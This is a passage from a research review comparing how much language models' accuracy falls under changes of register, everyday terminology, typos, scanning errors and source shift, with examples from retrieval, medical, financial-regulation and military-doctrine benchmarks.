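It is unclear whether the long words or the convoluted grammar caused the losses, since the rewrites changed both. In the synonym and grammar tests by Kostić and colleagues, changing the grammar alone had little effect. This may suggest that the words were responsible, although those grammatical changes were milder than the ones here. The speech-style maths problems tested by Hu and colleagues also lowered accuracy more than typing errors did, so a change of register can cause large losses without long words.

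### Casual questions mainly disrupt the search

Cao and colleagues also ran the models on PopQA without any retrieved passages. The relative drop averaged 10.8% over all five changes, compared with 22.5% for the full RAG systems. For casual questions, the drop almost disappeared. The models evidently handled "Yo, do you know who wrote Intensity?" about as well as the plain version, so nearly all the loss from casual wording must arise when the system searches with that wording.

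The other changes must then have averaged about 13% without retrieval. This makes sense for typos and round-trip translation, which can corrupt a name that the model needs with or without retrieval.

The effect of casual wording depends heavily on the search program. On MS MARCO, casual wording lowered recall, roughly how often the top five passages included the answer, by 40.4% with Contriever but by only 15.6% with ModernBERT. Llama 3.1 70B's answer match fell by 33.4% with Contriever and 19.0% with ModernBERT, on much the same kind of casual question.

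Part of the problem may be chatter rather than informality itself. The casual rewrites were on average almost 14 tokens longer than the originals, with additions such as "I'm super curious about it!" that give no information about the subject. Length alone does not explain the harm, since round-trip translation slightly shortened the questions and did more harm. Still, an informal question without greetings and asides might do less harm. For example, "Who wrote Intensity?" is less formal than "Who is the author of Intensity?" and adds no extra words for a search program to match.

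Larger models helped only with some changes. On PopQA, the drop for official-sounding questions fell from 22.4% with Qwen2.5 3B to 16.3% with Qwen2.5 72B, perhaps because the larger model makes better use of imperfect passages. The drop for round-trip translation stayed at about 33%, since a larger model still can't answer correctly from passages about the wrong subject. Additional search steps, such as expanding the question or reordering the results, raised some scores but did not eliminate the drops.

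These results suggest that, in systems that search, a change of register lowers scores more than a paraphrase does. On PopQA, these systems lost about 5 points with polite wording, 8 with casual wording and 10 with official prose, while an ordinary paraphrase usually lowers scores by less than 5 points on general-purpose tests. Without a search, casual wording had almost no effect, so it did no more harm than a paraphrase. But the paraphrase figures come from other models and mostly from multiple-choice questions, so this comparison is much less reliable than the one with typos.

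### Everyday words for medical terms

Zhao and Yang (2026) ran a narrower test, changing only medical terms, in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*. They replaced selected terms with everyday equivalents from the Consumer Health Vocabulary, a list that pairs the two. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 nano on 100 items from each of three sets: questions about biomedical research, questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and tweets to classify by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. Where an item came with a passage, they changed only the question.

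In a separate condition, the researchers kept the original terms and put a false health claim before the question, with a note that evidence did not support the claim.

| Accuracy drop (points) | Everyday terms | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Average | 1.4 | 7.2 |

A drop of 1.4 points is a net loss of about four answers in 300, too few to distinguish from no effect. The false claims clearly did more harm to these small models on average, though the size of that effect is uncertain for individual models. Mistral 7B was the only model whose confidence intervals with and without the claim did not overlap. A false claim adds content to the input, so it is not a change of register. The comparison is still useful to anyone running a health service for the public, because patients may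 use everyday words and express false beliefs in the same question.

The average loss from switching to everyday terms may also be low because many items changed very little. The vocabulary list doesn't cover every medical term, and a tweet about vaccines may contain few terms to replace. On the licensing-exam questions, which are full of clinical detail, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each lost 4 points, while GPT-4.1 nano gained 1.

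One of those exam questions shows how a harmless-looking replacement can cause an error. It concerned a patient with lupus and a blood clot in a deep vein, and the answer depended on laboratory results. The rewrite replaced the terms "prothrombin time" (a measure of how fast blood clots) and "platelets", which, according to Zhao and Yang, broke the connection between the question and the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B switched from the right option to a wrong one, while Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 nano still answered correctly.

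A technical term often links two parts of a text. When it changes in only one of them, the reader has to know that both names refer to the same thing. The same problem arises when an investor uses everyday words to ask about a company filing. The renamed theories in the MMLU synonym test may have caused errors in the same way.

Drug names were an early test case for this kind of terminology shift. *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024) reports this fragility after swapping brand names with generic ones in medical exam questions, such as "Advil" with "ibuprofen". A brand name and its generic equivalent refer to the same active ingredient but offer different clues. Most generic names ending in "-olol", for instance, belong to beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, while a brand name rarely shows what kind of drug it is. Such clues can also mislead.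 *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese drugs when identifying their ingredients.

### Noise in medical text

For comparison with everyday terms, *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested noise on health-related tasks. A GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older and much smaller medical model, classified the sentiment of tweets and the diseases described in medical abstracts. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. Joshi added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones (such as "decease" for "disease"), or deleted words, each at three levels of severity.

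Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases. Joshi scored each of 72 combinations of model, task and change with three or four measures, so the 270 cases are not separate experiments. Counting each combination once gives almost the same share, 40 of 72. Deleting words did the most harm. In four of the 24 combinations with deleted words, performance fell by more than half, which never happened with typing errors or similar-sounding words.

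This result fits the RAG experiments, where changes that removed information did the most damage. A model cannot recover the name of a disease that is missing from the question. However, deleting up to half of the words changes the meaning of many questions, so we can learn little from this test about paraphrase or register.

Some of the improvements are also less encouraging than they sound. One abstract described cancer of the gallbladder, and the dataset's official label was "digestive system disease". The model labelled it "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is at least as reasonable. When the noise damaged the words "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the official label, so its score went up because it had lost information about the patient's illness.

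### Register, specialty and source compared

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compares a change of register with a change of domain, which none of the preceding experiments did. It tests a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. The probe predicts whether a proposed answer to a medical question is correct. If it works, it could be used to warn doctors about wrong answers.

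The team took 500 US medical exam questions from MedQA, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the clipped shorthand of clinical notes, and internet slang with "tbh" and "lol". The team trained probes on the textbook versions for four models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and then changed one thing at a time.

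The register test used the same held-out questions in the other three styles. The specialty test kept the textbook style, with training on seven medical specialties and testing on eight others. The source test applied the original probe to two other sets of exam questions, MedMCQA from India and the medical part of MMLU.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. On textbook questions from MedQA, the average AUROC was 0.775.

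| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Register | 0.095 |
| Source: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Changing the specialty hurt performance a third as much as changing the register. On MedMCQA, the probe was not much better than guessing. Clinical notes were the hardest register for all four models, and patients' language was the easiest for three of them. Rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash gave a similar average fall of 0.079, so the result does not depend on Claude's style. Results were more mixed on 84 questions from real patients on a medical forum, where the probe reached 0.695 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.680 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.542 for Gemma 2 2B.

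The gap between register and source is less certain than it looks in the table, because the team chose the model's best layer separately for each register but kept the layer fixed for the new sources. Under three rules for choosing the layer, the fall for register ranged from 0.080 to 0.160. The largest of these falls is greater than the one for MMLU-medical but smaller than the one for MedMCQA.

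These losses are also in the probe's performance, and the model itself may lose less. A probe trained only on textbook prose can fail on clinical shorthand even if the model understands the shorthand. Two further results suggest that this happened to some extent. Training the probe on all four registers raised its AUROC on the three registers other than textbook prose by an average of 0.061. The fall across registers was also only 0.063 for the larger models when the team instead used the model's probability of answering "Yes" if asked whether the answer was correct.

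The large fall on MedMCQA is surprising, because both sets contain medical exam questions with four options. The losses from specialty and register together do not account for it, and neither does the format of the questions. When Mishra and colleagues had Claude rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions as patient cases in the style of MedQA, with the same answers, AUROC was 0.559, almost the same as the 0.561 for the originals. They suspect that the wrong answers cause the fall, since exam writers differ in how they make a false option tempting, but they have not tested this directly.

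## How do models cope with changed language in finance and financial regulation?

Language models answer questions about company reports somewhat less reliably when the questions use everyday words instead of financial terms. Typing errors in the question do almost no harm. On average, scanning errors in the report do more harm than everyday wording, especially to small models. Unlike these changes, a change in a table's units or in the applicable rule can change the correct answer.

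### Changed questions and damaged reports

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to both questions and documents with the FailSafeQA benchmark. The benchmark has 220 items based on 10-K filings, the annual reports that listed US companies submit to the securities regulator. Each item pairs an extract, usually more than 16,000 tokens long, with a question, a reference answer and the passages that support it. About one item in six asks for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, instead of an answer.

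The team made three changed versions of each question and one damaged version of each document. They tested 24 models from 2024 and early 2025, ranging from the small Phi-3-mini to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Qwen2.5 72B graded the answers from 1 to 6, and a grade of 4 or more counted as acceptable. A 4 allows minor omissions but no false statements. Averaging the published scores over the 24 models gives these accuracy drops, where a negative number means that a model improved:

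| Change | Example | Mean drop (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt question | "news paper" for "newspaper" | 1.3 | −2 to 5 |
| Shortened question | "Details on the capital conservation buffer mentioned?" | 2.0 | 0 to 8 |
| Question in lay terms | "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" | 4.3 | −4 to 9 |
| Scanning errors in the document | "Athera Mineralsi" for "Athena Minerals" | 7.3 | 0 to 17 |

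Lay wording lowered the score more than misspelling did for 21 of the 24 models. It also lowered scores about twice as much as shortening did. A shortened question loses its grammar but can keep a technical term such as "capital conservation buffer", while a lay question is a complete sentence without such terms. Kostić and colleagues similarly found that new words reduced accuracy more than new sentence structures did.

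Noise in the document hurt performance about six times as much as noise in the question. The two kinds of noise differed in severity as well as position, so this doesn't prove that documents are inherently more fragile. The scanning simulator could damage up to 10% of the characters across a whole report, and this damage increased the number of tokens by about 30%. Position probably matters too, since a damaged figure in a report is harder to recover from its context than a misspelt word in a question. In the paper's example, the simulator turned "2010" into "201o", which is easy to repair, but a 413-acre property misread as 418 acres would have looked normal.

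Scanning errors also affected small models more than large ones. The six models with 8 billion parameters or fewer lost 12.5 points to scanning errors, and the other 18 lost 5.6. Size helped much less with lay wording, where the two groups lost 4.8 and 4.2 points. The five closed models from Google and OpenAI lost more on average to lay wording (5.0 points) than to scanning errors (3.8), although o3-mini was an exception.

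The scanning result is more relevant to a bank's archive of signed agreements than to the annual reports Kamble and colleagues used. Companies file 10-K reports electronically, so a firm that analyses them can normally get clean text. Kamble and colleagues justify the test by citing contracts, which people print, sign and scan.

### Passing all five versions

A user who rephrases a question wants a correct answer each time. Kamble and colleagues therefore also calculate a worst-case score:

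R = (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ c(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its reference answer. T₁ to T₅ are the five versions, including the unchanged one, and c is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. The minimum is 0 if the model fails any version, so R is the share of items that the model answers acceptably in all five.

| Acceptable answers (%) | Original | Misspelt | Lay terms | Scanned | All five versions |
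|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98 | 96 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94 | 92 | 95 | 85 |
| o1 | 97 | 95 | 89 | 94 | 81 |
| Palmyra-Fin | 96 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 90 | 82 | 80 | 70 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86 | 85 | 79 | 69 | 58 |

The best model, o3-mini, fell from 98% to 90% when it had to handle all five versions of an item. It also scored 90% on scanned documents alone, so it failed the scanned version of nearly every item that it failed in any version. GPT-4o scored at least 92% on every version but handled only 85% of the items in all five, because different changes made it fail on different items.

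Part of the fall in the worst-case score may be chance, since a model's answers can change even when the wording doesn't, and five attempts give it more opportunities to fail than one. Kamble and colleagues compare R with the share of items that a model gets right in a single attempt at the original. It would be fairer to compare R with the share that the model gets right in all five attempts at the original.

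### Small differences, an interested judge and altered questions

With 220 items, one percentage point is about two items. If 8% of the items switched between acceptable and unacceptable, the drop for a single model would have a standard error of about two points. A difference of three points between two models could therefore easily be due to chance. The averages over 24 models are steadier, but all the models were tested on the same items, so one badly rewritten question could lower many scores at once.

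The study also has two conflicts of interest. The researchers work for Writer, which sells Palmyra-Fin, and the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, was one of the models tested. Neither seems likely to have distorted the drops much. The same judge graded the original and changed versions, so a general bias toward one model would largely cancel out, and Palmyra-Fin's worst-case score was only average.

Writer's model, Palmyra-Fin, came first on "compliance", a measure that combines the worst-case score with the ability to decline a question when the document is missing or irrelevant. The formula gives more weight to declining, which is Palmyra-Fin's strength. With equal weights, the rounded figures would put Qwen2.5 32B ahead, at 0.82 to 0.81.

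The rewritten questions are a bigger problem. Kamble and colleagues treat "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" as equivalent to a question about the main reason for that year's increase in revenue. But to many people, "making money" means making a profit, and profit can change much more than revenue. At ADDvantage Technologies, a cable equipment company whose filing appears in their paper, sales fell by 3% in 2018, while gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) fell by 24%. Growth in one division made up for about half of the other division's lost sales, but for hardly any of its lost gross profit, so a good explanation of the fall in profit would be wrong as an explanation of the fall in sales.

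Some of the 4.3-point drop may therefore come from questions whose meaning changed. An investor who asks such a question still risks getting an answer about the wrong quantity. To prevent this, the system would need to ask which quantity the investor means, because better understanding of synonyms wouldn't help.

FailSafeQA also tests register shift in only one direction, from expert questions to lay ones, and leaves the documents in financial language. A company that gives specialist documents to a general-purpose model faces the reverse problem. The lay-wording result is weak evidence of how well a model would handle that, because the larger models, at least, already answered about 95% of the expert questions acceptably.

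The test also doesn't include a search. Kamble and colleagues gave the model the right report for each lay question, whereas Cao and colleagues found that casual wording did most of its harm by making the search less accurate. In a separate condition, FailSafeQA pairs a question with a randomly chosen wrong report. GPT-4o declined to answer in only 52% of these cases and o3-mini in 67%, compared with 89% for Qwen2.5 32B and 95% for Palmyra-Fin. So if a search on a lay question returns the wrong report, some of the models that handle lay wording well may answer from it anyway. Realistic search errors are probably even harder to detect, because a faulty search tends to return last year's report from the right company.

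### Quarterly filings and units

Larsen, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *V-FiLLM*, changed the documents more systematically. They generated two kinds of financial table. One imitates US companies' quarterly reports (10-Q filings), and the other is a simplified sheet with consistent column names and units. They call the first kind real filings in their results section but describe both as synthetic in their method section. A program built each question as a series of calculations and computed the answer, so the answer key doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

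All six models scored higher on the filing-style tables than on the simplified ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, scored 97.2% and 80.8%. This does not show that messy documents are easier, because the simplified set included longer calculations. For two of the models, Larsen and colleagues also compared questions with the same number of steps:

| Accuracy (%) | Gemma 31B, filing style | Gemma 31B, simplified | DeepSeek V4 Flash, filing style | DeepSeek V4 Flash, simplified |
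|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 77.0 |
| 2 steps | 98.0 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 78.0 |
| 3 steps | 70.0 | 90.7 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| 4 steps | 72.0 | 94.3 | 70.0 | 93.0 |

On questions with three or four steps, scores were 21 to 26 points lower with the filing style. Larsen and colleagues attribute this to untidy layouts, footnotes and mixed units. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why both models did better on the filing style at one and two steps, where they also had to find figures in untidy tables. Perhaps the longer calculations combined figures in different units, or the program generated different kinds of question for the two tables.

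These results also show that an overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Gemma 31B scored 98.4% on the mixed set of filing-style questions. Its accuracy was roughly 71% on questions with three or four steps, so at most about one in twenty questions in the mixed set can have been that long. A bank whose analysts mostly ask multi-step questions would learn very little from the overall score.

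The largest reported losses came from changing the units or scale of a table. On the filing style, Gemma 31B fell from 98.4% to 3.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 96.4% to 22.0%. On the simplified tables, they fell to 57.0% and 38.0%. Replacing digits with similar-looking letters, as a faulty scan might, left them at 82.0% and 76.0% on the filing style. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes scanning errors as the most effective attack.

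Larsen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly read the numbers without checking the unit labels. This is plausible, but Gemma 31B's score of 3.0% after the unit change is so low that the scoring may be partly responsible. If a heading changes from "in thousands" to "in millions" and the numbers below it stay the same, every amount becomes a thousand times larger, so the answer key has to change too. With the old key, a model that read the new heading correctly would get no credit. The paper does not explain how the team changed the units or whether they updated the key. It also reports that Gemma 31B scored 26.0% when all the changes were combined, which is hard to reconcile with 3.0% for the unit change alone.

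The milder losses are also uncertain because the clean scores come from the mixed set of 250 questions, while the scores on changed tables come from sets of 100. Gemma 31B scored between 78% and 85% on filing-style tables with scanning errors, missing values, irrelevant information and similar changes. It averaged 85.0% on clean filing-style tables, with equal numbers of one- to four-step questions. If the sets of 100 had a similar mix, most of these changes did little harm.

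### From Treasury Bulletins to company filings

A system can also adapt too closely to the way one kind of document labels units. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury Bulletins. When a Bulletin states a unit, a table begins on the next non-blank line 95.2% of the time. A system that learns to look for units just above a table should therefore do well on Bulletins it has never seen, but it might miss the units in documents with a different layout.

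The researchers kept the language model fixed and tuned its harness, which consists of the instructions, memory, search rules and other software around the model. After one round of tuning, which added an instruction to keep an explicit unit for every number, a system scored 8.2 points higher than the untuned version on 49 Treasury questions. The researchers then changed the format of the search tool's results, but not the questions or answers, and the tuned system scored 5.1 points lower than the untuned one. With only 49 questions, the exact figures are unreliable, but the gain evidently depended on the format.

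*Bad Genius* also tests domain shift directly. The team ran harnesses tuned on Treasury Bulletins, without further tuning, on 150 questions about company filings from the FinanceBench benchmark. They compared an untuned harness with one tuned by HarnessEvolve, an existing method, and one tuned by CHASE, their own method, which rejects improvements that disappear when the format changes.

| Accuracy (%) | 76 new Treasury questions | 90 questions on other government documents | 150 questions on company filings |
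|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.0 | 27.0 | 73.2 |
| HarnessEvolve | 69.3 | 24.1 | 72.5 |
| CHASE | 68.9 | 30.4 | 73.2 |

On company filings, the tuned harnesses did about as well as the untuned one. For CHASE, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to +3.1 points. However, the tuning had gained only about one point on new Treasury questions, so there was little benefit to lose. The company-filing test also used a different underlying model (gpt-5.4 instead of gpt-5.6-sol) and a different scoring method, so subtracting its scores from the Treasury scores doesn't show how much performance fell because of the change in source.

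HarnessEvolve was the best of the three on new Treasury questions but the worst on the other government documents (middle column), which cover receipts and expenditures. It trailed CHASE on those documents by more than chance would explain.

Tuning can also fail within a single domain. A third method, Meta-Harness, tuned a system on 30 questions about company filings and raised its score on them from 81.1% to 84.4%. On 45 new questions from the same benchmark, the tuned system scored 9.8 points below the untuned one. Tuning on those 30 questions hurt performance more than moving from government documents to company ones did.

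### Terms that are almost synonyms

Replacing "gross profit" with "operating income" can change the right answer to a financial question, though a general reader might see it as a paraphrase because both terms seem to mean "profit". In one of the V-FiLLM examples, an invented company has a gross profit of $100,535 and an operating income of $80,626, which is about a fifth lower because it also subtracts operating expenses.

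Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinReasoning*, tested whether models notice such mistakes in Chinese financial texts. They inserted one to three errors into each long passage and asked 19 models to find, explain and correct them. Of the 600 items on terminology, 200 involve near-synonyms with different definitions, and the others involve colloquial or inconsistent terms. The published results combine all three groups, so they only indirectly measure how well models distinguish near-synonyms.

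| Average over 19 models | Terminology | Facts | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty sentence (0–100) | 20.6 | 40.0 | 21.5 |
| Overall score (0–100) | 40.9 | 52.7 | 40.7 |
| Both explained and corrected well | 16.1% | 32.9% | 39.0% |
| Failed at both | 48.0% | 33.2% | 31.6% |

Models often detected an error near a term but replaced the term with another plausible one that did not fit the definition. The stronger models scored far above average. GPT-5, for example, scored about 85 out of 100 for explaining terminology errors and 88 for correcting them, compared with averages of about 50 for both. Two of the models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, were also the judges, and each was somewhat biased towards its own family. GPT-5 belongs to neither family, so this bias is unlikely to explain its lead.

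Models trained on financial text can still be imprecise with financial terms. The three finance models in the test scored between 12.0 and 21.4 on terminology, while the general-purpose Qwen3 8B scored 32.4. The three models build on an older generation of Qwen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of financial training.

In another part of *FinReasoning*, a model made an error on a term that the document defined more narrowly than usual. Traders speak of a "golden cross" when one price indicator, K, rises above another, D. The benchmark counted one only if K was below D on the second-to-last day of the period and above it on the last, and K also had to be under 30. The model reported a crossing near the start of the period and answered that the signal was present. It had applied the usual definition instead of the benchmark's, and it cited only 2 of the 29 daily records that the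 calculation required.

### Defined terms, duties and exceptions

Regulations depend on such definitions throughout. The US rule on bank computer-security incidents defines two terms that sound interchangeable. A "computer-security incident" is one that causes actual harm to an information system or its data. A "notification incident" is a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted the bank's operations or is reasonably likely to do so. Only the second triggers the 36-hour reporting deadline. Replacing "notification incident" with "security incident" would read naturally but would require banks to report many minor problems.

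Other small changes of wording can also change a rule:

| Original wording | Natural-looking change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The bank shall notify | The bank should notify | A duty becomes advice |
| The bank may use email | The bank must use email | An option becomes a duty |
| Within 36 hours of determining that an incident has occurred | Within 36 hours of the incident | The deadline starts earlier |
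| Except for scheduled maintenance | (omitted) | Planned outages become reportable |

"Shall" and "must" usually both express a duty, so swapping them changes the register but not the rule. "May" gives permission, but "may not" usually prohibits something, and a model that reads it as "might not" mistakes a ban for a prediction. A general-purpose paraphrasing program may not preserve these differences, so someone who knows the rules has to check its output.

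Formatting can carry part of the meaning too. The handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority prints defined terms in italics and labels each provision with a letter, such as R for a binding rule or G for guidance. A program that extracts plain text may drop the italics, leaving no sign that an ordinary-looking word has a special definition. Every character may still be correct, so a test of typing or scanning errors would not detect this loss.

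Exceptions and cross-references cause trouble mainly in RAG systems, which usually split documents into short passages and search them. A rule may state a duty in one paragraph, make it "subject to" another, and define its key term in a third. If the search returns only the passage with the duty, the model may read it correctly and still apply the rule to a case that the exception covers. FailSafeQA cannot reveal these errors because Kamble and colleagues limited its questions to ones that a short citation can answer.

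### When another rule applies

The same question can have opposite answers in different jurisdictions. Suppose an accountant asks whether a company may value its inventory as if it sold its newest goods first. US accounting standards allow this, but the international standards (IFRS), which most other countries require or permit for listed companies, do not.

Time has the same effect, because accounting rules change. Goodwill is the amount that a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable net assets. US companies wrote it off gradually until the early 2000s, but listed companies now keep it on their books and test it for losses in value. The filings in FailSafeQA come from 1998, 1999, 2017 and 2018, before and after this change. Comparing the older and newer filings might show whether models apply today's practice to old accounts, but Kamble and colleagues don't report results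 by year. Their questions would also need to change, since a model can answer most of them by finding the stated fact without knowing the accounting rules.

A change in how a financial figure is calculated is sometimes disclosed only in a footnote. *Bad Genius* reproduces a Treasury table that includes US holdings of special drawing rights, a reserve asset created by the International Monetary Fund. According to the table's footnote, the Fund changed its method of valuing them in July 1974. A model comparing the holdings before and after that date could retrieve both numbers correctly and still mistake the change in method for a change in wealth.

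### Misreading a rule or using an old one

A wrong answer about a regulation may come from misreading the current text or from relying on an outdated one. The content of the answer often gives a clue. Suppose a Canadian bank asks how soon it must report a computer incident, now that the regulator OSFI has shortened the limit from 72 hours to 24:

| Answer | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| Within 72 hours | The 2019 advisory, from memory or from an old document |
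| Within 36 hours | The American rule |
| Only if the incident is material | The old threshold, or a definition from another country |
| Reporting within 24 hours is recommended | Misreading of a requirement as advice |

The clues are not proof, since a model may also guess. A more reliable test is to ask the question twice, once without any documents and once with the current rule attached. If the model is wrong only without the document, it lacks current knowledge, and supplying the text fixes the problem. If it is wrong both times, it has either misread the text or answered from its training instead. Repeating the test with an invented limit in the attached rule, such as 31 hours, helps to separate these two causes. A model that reads the text correctly should answer "31 hours", while one that relies on its training will give a real limit, past or present.

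Misreading a reworded rule and missing an amendment need different remedies. Training a model on many rewordings of a rule may help it read the rule correctly, but this training cannot supply an amendment that is missing from the data. An up-to-date document collection supplies the amendment, but the model can still misread it.

The available legal tests measure two different problems. ChatGPT-5.1 answered questions on amended statutes without search or documents, so its poor results mainly reflect missing or outdated knowledge. WuYu-EnvLE-Bench gives the model the altered provision and tests whether it uses the text. The finance experiments measure neither problem directly, because the questions in FailSafeQA and V-FiLLM are about reported figures and the 61 rules in FinReasoning stay the same throughout.

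A single case from *FinReasoning*, however, shows that a model can rely on other information instead of the supplied text. The task was to find inserted errors by comparing a passage with the accompanying evidence. The passage correctly mentioned a potential adjustment by the Federal Reserve to a capital rule for banks. A model marked this sentence as an error and changed it to say that the Federal Reserve had already adjusted the rule. According to the paper, the model had treated the task as a check against outside knowledge. A compliance officer needs to know whether a rule is proposed or in force, because that determines whether the bank has to act yet.

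## What do tests on military documents show?

Large language models answer most questions about published US military doctrine correctly, while small ones make more mistakes. No public test seems to rewrite the same military content in several registers, or to compare the effect with that of paraphrase and noise. A low score on a military test may be due to missing knowledge, harder questions or unfamiliar language, and the score alone can't show which.

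### Ordinary words with official definitions

Military text is full of abbreviations, but a reader can at least see that they need looking up. One example from US doctrine, which Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, use in their training data, is F2T2EA. It stands for the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Everyday words with official definitions are riskier because they look familiar:

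| Term | Likely everyday reading | US military meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free zone | An area without weapons | An air-defence zone where crews may fire at any target they have not positively recognised as friendly |
| Fix (Army tactics) | Repair | Prevent an enemy force from moving away from a location for a certain time |
| Proportionality (self-defence) | Force equal to the attack | Force that may exceed the attack in intensity, but not what the situation requires |

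A word's meaning can also depend on the document. In F2T2EA, to "fix" a target is to determine where it is, not to stop it from moving. In the law on attacks, "proportionality" compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes questions on both.

Orders have a fixed format, usually five paragraphs covering the situation, the mission, its execution, supplies, and command and communications. The US Army calls the fourth paragraph "Sustainment" and the Marine Corps calls it "Administration and Logistics", which is a pure terminology shift. But when allies use the same word for different things, the right answer changes. A cavalry squadron is the size of a battalion in the US Army but the size of a company, a much smaller unit, in the British Army, so an allied planner who asks how many soldiers "one squadron" will bring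 needs to know which army the squadron belongs to.

A NATO research team has stressed that chatbots need accurate knowledge of military language and jargon, according to *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). The available tests measure this knowledge only indirectly.

### SALUTE, before and after training

Park and colleagues, from Korea University and the defence company Hanwha Systems, built a benchmark, Salute-Bench, and an adapted model. They collected 8,119 US military and government publications and ten years of official defence news from the US and Britain. They set aside 1,200 passages for the benchmark, divided equally among eight kinds of question. Four kinds concern doctrine, such as the steps of a process, and four concern news, such as the purpose of an exercise.

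Qwen3 30B wrote questions and answers from these passages, then turned them into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-5 removed questions it judged faulty and multiple-choice questions it judged too easy. This left 2,638 open questions and 973 of about 8,100 multiple-choice questions. Another model graded the answers to the open questions. Five defence practitioners checked a sample of 400 questions and accepted all of them, though a question could fail one criterion and still be accepted.

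The researchers then adapted Qwen3 8B by training it first on doctrine, then on 255,000 question-and-answer pairs about defence mixed with general examples, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B Base, before adaptation | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| After training on doctrine | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| After question-and-answer training | 85.1 | 63.5 |
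| After all three stages | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, the standard chat version | 77.3 | 55.2 |
| The chat version with document search | 80.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 72.3 |

The other unadapted models of similar size, from the Llama, Ministral, Tulu and Granite families, scored between 63.0% and 77.8% on multiple choice.

Adaptation raised the base model's multiple-choice score by 14 points. Some of this gain may come from learning what questions and answers by Qwen3 30B look like, since Qwen3 30B wrote both the training pairs and the benchmark. That can't explain the first 6.5 points, which came from a training stage with no such pairs. But a model trained on doctrine learns both facts and military language, so this gain doesn't show which of the two the base model lacked.

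The published scores for the eight kinds of question, combined by source, show that the base model got 69% of the doctrine questions and 78% of the news questions right. After adaptation it got 83% and 92%, so the gap stayed at nine points. If unfamiliar doctrinal language had caused the gap, training on about 107 million tokens of doctrine should have narrowed it, so the doctrine questions may just be harder. However, the question-and-answer training contained more news than doctrine, which could have hidden an improvement in reading doctrine.

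The document search result probably understates what search can do. To avoid giving away answers, Park and colleagues removed the passages behind the test questions from the searchable collection, so the system could find only related text. A headquarters would normally keep the governing document in its collection.

### From Army quizzes to an oral examination

The US Army had tried a similar adaptation earlier. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, report that analysts used a small open model, T0, to summarise documents from a large Army experiment. It often did well but did poorly on text full of jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. The analysts didn't test the same documents in plain English, so the technical content may have caused as much difficulty as the jargon.

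Ruiz and Sell trained three versions of an Army model, TRACLM, and built a set of tests called MilBench. The easiest test to interpret has 577 multiple-choice questions from Army courses and the military academy at West Point. The three versions scored 31%, 58% and 70%, but each used a newer base model as well as different training, so the improvement can't be attributed to Army text alone. Llama 3 8B scored 73% without any Army-specific training.

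MilBench also has a "Paraphrase" test, in which the model decides whether a sentence correctly paraphrases a paragraph. This does not measure robustness to paraphrase, because the model does not answer the same question in two wordings, which would be needed to calculate an accuracy drop or flip rate. The first version of TRACLM, which could not reliably follow instructions, scored higher on this test than the third.

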